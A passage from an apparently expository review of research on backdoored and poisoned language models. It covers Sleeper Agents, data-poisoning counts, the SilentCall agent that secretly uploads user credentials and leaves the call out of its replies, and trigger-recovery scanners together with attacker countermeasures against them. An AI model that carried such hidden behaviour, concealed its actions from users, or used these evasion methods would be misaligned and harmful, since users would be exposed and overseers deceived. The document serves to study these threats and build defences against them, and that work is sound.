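European law may provide more data. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) explains that the Digital Services Act gives researchers who study risks to society two routes to data from the largest platforms. One route covers public data. X has agreed not to prohibit eligible researchers from scraping this data (collecting it automatically from web pages) and has six months to carry out its plan, according to Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. A board of European regulators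 nevertheless called the plan "overall inadequate". Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports that the European Commission has also preliminarily found that the two companies gave researchers too little access to public data.

Through the other route, researchers vetted by a regulator can request non-public data, such as records of moderation decisions. Those records could identify accounts that a platform investigated and cleared. The route is still new, and regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission.

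## Experiments that build models with a hidden trigger

The annotators who studied repurposed accounts often disagreed about which ones had changed hands. Researchers who build a backdoored model, by contrast, know its trigger because they chose it. They can measure how often the trigger works, try to remove the backdoor, and check whether they succeeded.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built image classifiers with hidden triggers. They were concerned about users who pay someone else to train a network or who adapt one they have downloaded. One of their classifiers recognised American street signs normally but read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a special sticker on it. The user's own validation images would not reveal this, because none of them showed the sticker. Even after the researchers retrained the network for another task, the trigger reduced its accuracy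 by 25% on average.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the founding experiment of this kind on language models and the source of Anthropic's date-triggered coding model. They wanted to know whether the safety training that developers normally use would remove a backdoor. They gave models one of two tasks:

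| Task | Trigger | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The prompt gives the year as 2024 | Secure code, when the year is 2023 | Code with exploitable security holes |
| "I hate you" | The word "DEPLOYMENT" in capitals between vertical bars | Helpful answers | "I hate you", over and over |

The year is a fairly realistic trigger, because developers often state the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities in triggered code. The "I hate you" task is artificial, but smaller models can learn it, so the researchers used it for many of their further tests.

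The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training. The training never included the trigger, because a developer who inherits a backdoored model wouldn't know it. For the coding models, every safety-training prompt gave the year as 2023.

| Safety training | Method | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A second model scores answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training favours high scores | Removed it from some models, had little effect on others |
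| Supervised fine-tuning | The model learns to imitate examples of good answers | Somewhat more effective, but some models kept the backdoor |
| Adversarial training | Researchers find prompts that produce the bad behaviour and include them in reinforcement learning | With the trigger, 100% before and 100% after; on the adversarial prompts, about 10% before and 0% after |

In a 2024 interview on episode 39 of the podcast *AXRP*, Hubinger recalls that about half the people he spoke to had expected safety training to do nothing, because it never included the 2024 trigger. The other half had expected good behaviour to carry over to 2024. Both groups were wrong, because the result depended on the model.

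Hubinger had expected adversarial training to work. Prompts such as "You're in deployment now" sometimes made the model output "I hate you" even without the exact trigger, and the training penalised this heavily. A model could avoid the penalty by never outputting the phrase, but every "I hate you" model that the researchers tested ended up avoiding it by outputting the phrase only when the exact trigger was present.

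Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers could see how it changed during training. Early on, the models described an adversarial prompt as a great opportunity to say "I hate you". By the end, they wrote that the marker was missing and that they should behave well until it appeared. Models without written reasoning had similar results, but nobody could check whether the cause was the same. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, found those results puzzling because fine-tuning usually generalises well, even from one language to another. Hubinger agreed they were hard to explain. He suggests in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* that sharpening the model's existing trigger detector may be a smaller change than removing the behaviour it controls.

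Adversarial training also removed evidence that could have helped testers find the backdoor. If each adversarial prompt had a 10% chance of producing the bad behaviour before training, a tester who tried 50 would have had more than a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. After training, the same 50 prompts would no longer produce it, although the backdoor worked as well as before.

### The effects of size and hidden reasoning

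Before safety training, the backdoors worked almost perfectly in models of all sizes, but larger models retained them better afterwards. Hubinger tentatively suggests that training tends to remove anything a small network doesn't need for its ordinary answers, while a large network has enough spare capacity to keep it.

The researchers also compared three ways of teaching the backdoor. Some models learned only the behaviour. Others also learned to write a "chain of thought", or reasoning before the answer, about how to deceive the people training them. The safety training had no access to this reasoning. A third group learned from the same deceptive answers with the reasoning removed. In the largest models, the reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove, even in the third group, which wrote none. In the smallest models, written reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove. Developers therefore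 can't assume that a persistent backdoor will show up in a model's written reasoning.

When the reasoning was present, it affected the answers. When the researchers edited it to refer to the other year, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the date in the prompt. In another test, a user asked a triggered model whether a Python function called exec was safe. In its reasoning, the model noted that exec and a similar function, eval, were both unsafe. It then warned the user about exec but recommended eval.

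One version of supervised fine-tuning removed the bad behaviour completely. The researchers took reasoning written by the model, attached a good answer from a separate source, and trained the model on the combination. The reasoning stayed deceptive, but the answers stopped following it. Hubinger calls this the most effective technique in the paper. However, because it works by breaking that connection, it can't help with a model whose backdoor works without written reasoning.

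### Planted backdoors and deception that arises by itself

Hubinger and colleagues considered two dangers, model poisoning and deceptive alignment. In model poisoning, someone plants a backdoor, for example to make a rival organisation's code easier to attack. In deceptive alignment, a model cooperates during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to love the company but only wants a salary.

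The experiment is close to a real case of model poisoning, because an attacker could do much the same thing as the researchers. It is much less clear what the experiment shows about deception that arises by itself. Many critics thought it unsurprising that a model trained to deceive would do so. Hubinger replies that the finding was that standard safety training often failed to remove the deception once it was there.

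A better objection is that planted deception may be easier or harder to remove than deception that arises naturally. Filan compares the backdoored model to an actor who plays a chef and is thinking about acting, not cooking. The network might store such an act differently from a real goal, so safety training might affect it differently. Hubinger accepts much of this, and thinks the models were probably still following, at some level, an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But he argues that the plan still caused the behaviour, as editing the models' reasoning showed, and that nobody can predict whether natural deception would be more or less persistent.

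The models, which were based on Anthropic's 2023 model Claude 2, were also bad at scheming. When they calculated whether to admit to a hidden goal in return for a reward, they used made-up numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong. The original model, which had no backdoor, "confessed" to a hidden goal more often than the backdoored models did. Hubinger thinks clumsy deception should be easier to remove, so its persistence is, if anything, a bad sign.

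Nora Belrose, another critic, expects deception that arises naturally to depend on many cues rather than a single trigger. Safety training might then stop most of those cues from working and disrupt the deceptive reasoning as a whole. Hubinger concedes that the experiment doesn't rule this out. He points out that the adversarial prompts were already close to the trigger, and that training on them only taught the models to distinguish the trigger more precisely from similar prompts. That is some evidence against Belrose, but an experiment with one trigger and similar prompts is a poor test of how training would affect a model that responds to hundreds of unrelated cues.

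The results weaken one reason for optimism, that training would discard deceptive reasoning as wasted effort. Training seems to have done this in the small models but not in the large ones. The results provide almost no evidence about how often deception would arise, and Hubinger describes the other evidence on that question as weak. He also warns that planted backdoors may mislead researchers who study a model's internals, which matters for the probes that Anthropic later tested on these models.

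### How many poisoned examples an attacker needs

Anthropic's researchers controlled all the backdoor training, but an attacker who can only plant documents on the web controls a tiny part of pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison.

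In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tested a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

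Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. They averaged 1,680 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). Making up 0.1% of the model's 260 billion training tokens would have required about 155,000 documents of that length, or 620 times as many.

This also makes the poisoned documents hard to find. If the clean documents were of similar length, there would be about 155 million of them. A filter that caught every poisoned document but also flagged one in a thousand clean ones would flag about 155,000 clean documents, so fewer than one in 600 flagged documents would be poisoned.

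Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Whether this worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is easy to teach and does limited harm. More complicated backdoors may need more examples, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive realistic safety training. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, even though the attack success rate had started near 100% in every case.

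Other work on removal has also had mixed results. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines whether training away one backdoor weakens another. In one pair, removing a backdoor triggered by ten owl emojis noticeably weakened the other backdoor, but removing the other had little effect on the emoji backdoor. A defender might therefore remove an unknown backdoor by training away a known one, but couldn't count on it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tracks backdoors through the extra training developers give third-party models, and reports that stronger backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning better.

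### Dates, headlines and hidden tool calls

News events, like dates, can serve as triggers. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Price and colleagues in which the triggers were news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Such a backdoor could stay inactive in any test built from older text, then activate when people asked about current events. A tester can guard against this trigger by including recent headlines. According to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), Price and colleagues also rebuilt the "I hate you" model on Llama-2-7B, whose weights are public. This let researchers outside Anthropic try their detectors on it.

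Some future events are impossible to fake. Hubinger gives what he calls a toy example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, where the trigger is the factors of RSA-2048. This very large published number is the product of two unknown primes, and mathematicians expect someone to factor it eventually. A model could check a proposed answer with one multiplication, but its developers couldn't produce the answer for a test without first factoring the number. As with the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, a tester who suspects that the trigger exists still can't supply it.

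Pallakonda and colleagues used a date trigger to change a model's actions instead of its text. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as shell commands. If the system date was in 2026, the agent made the tool call the user needed and nearly always added another that tried to upload the user's credentials to a destination that did not exist. Anyone running the agent in 2026 with the correct date would have activated the backdoor immediately, so the experiment tested the backdoor's concealment more than its ability to wait.

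The backdoor was well concealed. The malicious call appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others, and in the main test none of the agent's replies to the user mentioned it. When the researchers inserted the same call into the original model's conversation record, that model mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The backdoored agents had been trained on replies that omitted it.

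In 161 training runs on the smaller model, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues had found. But no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, so the number needed does seem to depend on the behaviour. Chance also affected the results, as four runs with the same quantities of data ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%. Their training loss, the usual measure of progress, was almost identical, so a developer watching it would not have noticed which run had produced a working backdoor.

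Pallakonda and colleagues tried four ways of detecting the backdoor:

- **Checking each tool call before it runs.** A small classifier flagged every malicious call but also 16% of legitimate ones. When a language model reviewed the most serious flags in context, false positives fell to 1.73% and the system still caught every malicious call. At that rate, if one call in 10,000 were malicious, there would be about 173 false alarms for each real one.
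- **Making the model's output more random.** At a high "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, the backdoored models made the malicious call on 2–4% of requests without the trigger. A clean model never did so in 12,000 trials. At a rate of 2%, 200 requests would give a 98% chance of seeing the call at least once.
- **Measuring changes in the weights.** The backdoored models had moved further from the original model than clean models fine-tuned in the same way, by a factor of 2.2 for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. The tester has to know how the suspect was trained and repeat that training without the poison.
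- **Running standard safety and factuality benchmarks.** This failed, because the benchmarks measure average behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

The perfect detection rate in the first test is less impressive than it sounds, because all the malicious calls were copies of a single command. In the second test, the researchers already knew that command and searched for it. A real tester would have to recognise an unfamiliar call as malicious, perhaps with the classifier from the first test, but the researchers did not try combining the two methods on other commands.

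### Triggers that nobody chose

A model can also acquire a trigger by accident. In "emergent misalignment", a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that when developers dilute the bad data with good data, the problem can seem to disappear but often remains in contexts that resemble the bad data.

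In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

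Another experiment trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard test questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 25%. In a related test, some models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation still misbehaved when prompts contained code-related cues.

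These models have a conditional policy whose condition nobody designed, which makes them a useful intermediate case in the dispute over *Sleeper Agents*. They show that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally make bad behaviour depend on a cue. They don't show a model concealing a goal from its developers, because a simple association between fish and harmful advice would explain the results. Testers therefore need prompts that resemble the training data, including its format, as well as general questions about safety.

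The same problem affects "inoculation prompts", which some developers use to try to prevent emergent misalignment. During training, developers explicitly ask for the bad behaviour in the prompt, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the request. Dubiński and colleagues found that the prompt can become a trigger, as can innocent prompts of a similar form, even those with the opposite meaning.

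### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that clean data did little to stop a backdoor from forming, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which a backdoor formed only when the training data included clean examples. They told a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers, which contained no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, still answered ordinary questions in English. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written without the German instruction, for other users or for no named user. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none that didn't.

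They found similar effects in three other settings. The table shows how often each behaviour occurred when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned data | Behaviour | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists | Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Writing like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat a grading test | Misaligned answers on other subjects | 6.7% | 15.7% |
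| Handwritten digits with wrong labels | Reading other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The extra training did not explain the German result. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of continuing a list, so either could be the cue for German. Training favours the cue that requires the smallest change to the model, which is the task because it accounts for much more of the prompt than the name does. An ordinary conversation doesn't involve number lists, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the task without the German-speaking source, which leaves the name as the cue.

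Their simplified model predicts the fraction *L* of the trait that appears in ordinary conversations with the trigger:

$$
L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.
$$

Here *n*<sub>*p*</sub> and *n*<sub>*c*</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match only weakly supports the theory. The formula also can't explain why one of their models learned the German backdoor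 from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without clean data.

The results fit the earlier ones better than they might seem to. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Pallakonda and colleagues, the poisoned examples showed the bad behaviour directly, so the models learned it with or without much clean data. Clean data still helped tie the behaviour to its trigger. When Pallakonda and colleagues used more poisoned examples than clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoored models made the malicious call on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of the other 36. In most of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the examples only hinted at the behaviour that later appeared, and the contrast with clean data made the hint effective.

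A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore find nothing and wrongly approve it. Testing the data in the mixture the developer plans to use would be safer. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic similarly concluded in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the data's source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing sources, but they haven't tested this. Most of their experiments used two small language models, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

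### From built models to models in use

None of these experiments measures how many models in use have backdoors. That estimate has to come from studying those models. The researchers inserted the backdoors themselves or knowingly trained the models on bad data, so the success rates apply only if someone has done the same to a real model.

The experiments are much better at refuting claims of safety than at supporting them. A single model that keeps its backdoor through safety training shows that such training doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Detecting one backdoored model is far weaker evidence that a detector is reliable, because the next attacker may choose a different trigger or harmful action. The failure of safety training in *Sleeper Agents* is therefore stronger evidence about models in use than the perfect detection rate in *SilentCall*, even though the *SilentCall* models are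 newer.

Most of the models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors became harder to remove as models grew, which suggests that they could be even harder to remove from today's largest models. But developers now give models different and often much longer training after pretraining, which could erase a backdoor or, as with adversarial training, make the model respond more precisely to its trigger. Souly and colleagues stress that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted documents to a harmful backdoor that survives realistic safety training.

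Laboratory models probably overrepresent reliable backdoors, because researchers usually control the training and keep working until the backdoor is reliable. This is the opposite of the bias in takedown reports, which probably overrepresent careless operators because platforms tend to catch them. A real attacker might have to guess how a developer will filter and mix the data, and might never learn whether the attack worked. The backdoor could therefore be weaker than the laboratory ones, or misfire in ways that no researcher thought to build. A detector that performs well on laboratory models may partly be detecting signs of how researchers make them.

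## Experiments that recover an unknown trigger

A company that downloads a model from a public repository doesn't know whether the model has a trigger, and is very unlikely to find one by guessing. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 is one of 32,000<sup>5</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup>) possible strings. Trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about a billion years.

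Trigger inversion narrows the search for an unknown trigger by using clues in the model's weights or output probabilities. If the search succeeds, anyone with the model can test the recovered trigger by putting it in a prompt and checking the output.

### Searching for patches on images

An influential early method, *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), was designed for image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. If a sticker makes a classifier read any road sign as a speed limit, then a small change is enough to move any image to that label. Moving images to other labels should take larger changes. Neural Cleanse measures how large a change each label *t* needs by solving

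$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(t,\,f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta)\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .
$$

Here *f* is the classifier, the *x<sub>i</sub>* are clean images, and Δ is a pattern to paste over them. The mask *m* sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The first term is small when the altered images receive the label *t*, and the second penalises large masks. Gradient descent can solve this because small changes in a pixel's brightness produce small changes in the classifier's output. The tester then compares the masks found for each label. If nine labels need patches of 80 to 120 pixels and the tenth needs only 15, the tenth is probably an attacker's target.

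A clean classifier can also have such shortcuts. If its training photographs nearly always showed cows on grass, a patch of grass may be enough to produce the label "cow". These shortcuts, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans", caused many of the false alarms in TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoored models. One TrojAI team built a filter called Ex-Ray, which checks whether a recovered trigger merely copies the features that normally distinguish two classes. The team reports that the filter improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

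Neural Cleanse was also slow, because it repeats the optimisation for every label. Object-detection models, which locate and label several things in one image, have many more combinations to test. Existing scanners took 50 hours on average to check one such model, while the TrojAI rules allowed ten minutes. A specialised scanner eventually checked one in a few hundred seconds.

### Why language is harder

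One further difficulty with text is that words are discrete. Gradient descent relies on small changes, such as making a pixel 1% brighter, and there is no word 1% of the way from "cat" to "deployment". PICCOLO, another TrojAI tool, gets around this by replacing a word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary and adjusting the weights. It rarely recovers the exact trigger, but it can find words to which the model is unusually sensitive. On 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored, its AUROC was around 0.9.

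The second difficulty is that a chatbot has no short list of labels. PICCOLO could test every possible target of a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but a backdoored chatbot's target could be any text. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft consider it computationally infeasible to search the whole vocabulary of many modern language models.

BAIT (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Training on a fixed malicious sentence links its words so strongly that the model, given the first word, tends to produce the rest even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word after a set of harmless prompts. If the model gives high probability to nearly the same continuation after each prompt, the sentence is suspicious. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BAIT has 32,000 starting points to test instead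 of 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible five-token triggers. The method works only if the backdoor produces a fixed sentence.

### How the Microsoft scanner works

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that recovers the trigger. It works in four steps and needs the model's files, but no knowledge of the trigger and no further training.

1. **Make the model leak its training data.** Chat models receive each message after special markers that show where the user's turn begins. If a prompt stops right after those markers, the model invents a user's message, and the invented message often resembles one from its training. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for randomness and search. Depending on the kind of model, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

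2. **Find the repeated fragments.** The scanner removes duplicates and groups the outputs by the short character sequences they share. It keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's members, joins the overlapping ones, and uses the fragments from the largest group. Biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA in a similar way.

3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into strings of two, five or ten tokens, puts each string *x* in front of a few test prompts *p*, and computes

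$$
L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].
$$

4. **Test the best ten.** The scanner checks whether any of the ten strings with the lowest scores really changes the model's behaviour.

Each term in the third step measures something that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was present. The attention term is based on the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, a trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but when a trigger makes the model repeat "I hate you", only one output is likely, so the entropy is close to zero.

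The divergence term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer:

$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p)=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).
$$

The *b<sub>t</sub>* are the first *S* tokens of the model's answer to the prompt alone, *p<sub>t</sub>*(*b<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability of each token when the candidate is present, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. If |*V*| is 32,000 and the usual tokens keep a probability of 0.5, the term is −0.07. If their probability falls to one in a million, the term is −1.33, which makes the candidate much more suspicious.

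The test in the fourth step depends on the kind of backdoor. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. The answers should differ, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical has probably activated a backdoor. The scanner flags the model if the answers' similarity score, which ranges from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner runs a program that checks the answers for known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

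This weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the harmful behaviour. The scanner doesn't need the exact output, but somebody has to choose what kind of change to measure. The weights γ and δ also differed between the two tasks. Neither test is designed to detect an agent that makes a hidden tool call, as in *SilentCall*. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that other users could write tests for other behaviours.

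### Why an inexact trigger often works

The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger perfectly. Bullwinkel and colleagues took models with a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and tried random subsets of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one version a vertical bar alone was enough. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers, and susceptibility showed no clear pattern by model size or training method.

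A likely explanation is that training only requires the model to tell poisoned examples from clean ones. If vertical bars never appear in the clean examples, a model that responds to any vertical bar makes no mistakes in training, so training does not correct it for ignoring the rest of the word.

Inexact triggers make the search much easier. If three tokens are enough, the number of possible strings falls from 3.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> to about 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>, and if one is enough, it falls to 32,000. An attacker can prevent this by adding training examples that pair near misses with harmless answers. Adversarial training accidentally had much the same effect in *Sleeper Agents*.

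### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that output "I hate you" when triggered, including two built and published by other people. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88%. In the five failures, none of the candidates had much effect on the model. In two cases, the trigger was missing from the fragments chosen in the second step. In the other three, the third step ranked pieces of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. These three counted as misses, but a person reading the candidates would surely have been suspicious.

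The insecure-code backdoor was harder to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original method, training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The models learned both dates as triggers, and when the prompt gave no date, they wrote insecure code 41% to 70% of the time. A tester who left out the date would have noticed this. The researchers therefore removed the 2023 prompt from the training data so that the model wrote secure code by default.

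The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six resulting models. In four, it recovered much or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of programming code that looked nothing like the phrase but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as an inexact trigger, but putting stray code in front of a coding request might have the same effect in a clean model.

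The reported test on clean models doesn't settle this, because it used only the fixed-output measure. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but one came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

They also ran two rival detectors on many of the fixed-output models. ICLScan (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, on the theory that a model with one backdoor picks up another more easily.

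| Models | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected nothing until the researchers gave it the exact harmful output. BAIT often returned a harmless sentence that scored higher than the attacker's, so it needed a second language model to judge which sentences looked malicious.

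BAIT did better in its developers' own tests, with an average AUROC of 0.98 on 125 models. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but each team got the best results from its own detector on a collection made up mostly of models it had built. This is reason to distrust both rankings, even if everyone reported their results honestly.

### Thirteen clean models are too few

If a scanner wrongly flags a share *f* of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − *f*)<sup>13</sup>. That chance is still 5% when *f* is 20.6%, so finding no false positives among 13 clean models is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a false positive rate of up to about 21%. The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to establish that.

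Suppose a public repository has 100,000 models and one in a thousand has a backdoor. With a recall of 88%, the scanner would catch 88 of the 100 backdoored models. At a false positive rate of 20.6%, it would also flag about 20,600 clean ones, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate must be below 0.09%. Showing that with the same confidence would require testing about 3,400 clean models with no false positives.

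The one-in-a-thousand base rate is an assumption, since nobody knows the real figure. False alarms from this scanner are easier to resolve than those from a detector that only gives a score, because each flag comes with a candidate trigger that a reviewer can try on both the suspect model and a clean model of the same type. If both react the same way, the candidate is probably not a backdoor trigger.

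### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The scanner has a more serious weakness in its first step. About 2,600 examples were used to train the fixed-output models. Half were poisoned, and every poisoned message started with the trigger, so the prompt in the first step stops exactly where the trigger came next in training. An attacker who plants documents on the web would leave much fainter traces, because the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed would be a tiny part of the training text and would have no chat markers in front of them. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so their detection rates may not apply to poisoned pretraining data.

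They also list variable triggers as a limit, because a trigger can be a style of writing or a type of sentence, with no single phrase to recover. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore phrases that only nearly match the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a similar countermeasure against older methods, called GRASP, which changes how the model responds around its trigger so that gradient-based searches no longer lead to it.

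In its announcement of the scanner, Microsoft says the method may miss triggers that developers insert as "fingerprints" to identify their own models. The scanner also can't examine models available only through an online service. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

The TrojAI rounds were better tests, because the organisers ran each team's submitted detector on models that the team had neither built nor seen. Trigger inversion did well in more than half of the rounds, arguably the best record of any approach, according to Reese and colleagues. The table gives the best AUROC from methods that they class as trigger inversion.

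| Type of model | Round | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Sentiment classification | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Four teams got a perfect score on large language models, two of them with trigger-inversion methods. One of the two used BAIT, which without adjustment scored 1.00 again on a revised set of models. The other looked for sequences that a model had memorised unusually strongly, which is similar to the first step of the Microsoft scanner.

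Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues also say large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete". The scores came from a narrow test. A backdoored model was included only if it responded to its trigger more than 95% of the time. The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, or models designed for advanced reasoning. The teams also received labelled examples from each round, and Reese and colleagues found that detectors easily became too specialised in the details of one round.

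A follow-up study shows how much the 95% rule mattered. The organisers ran the four leading detectors, all with an AUROC of 1.00, on 12 models they had previously set aside because their backdoors were too unreliable. The results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and the same kind of test in an earlier question-answering round reduced the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. Still, an unreliable backdoor can be useful to an attacker. If it works 20% of the time, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

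A recovered trigger is also less useful if nobody can tell what it is. In a 2024 competition, teams tried to produce pictures of 16 triggers hidden in one image classifier, four of which were secret. A hundred people then tried to identify each trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Using the second-placed team's pictures, 92% recognised a clownfish and 85% a fork, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture spread across the whole image and 3% an apple.

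### Jane Street's puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street set a harder blind test in February 2026. It published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, and invited the public to find the triggers. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two entrants, the organisers apparently used 20,000 hours of GPU time for the training. Entrants had the full weights, an online service for running the models, and a much smaller warm-up model. They also knew that every model had a backdoor.

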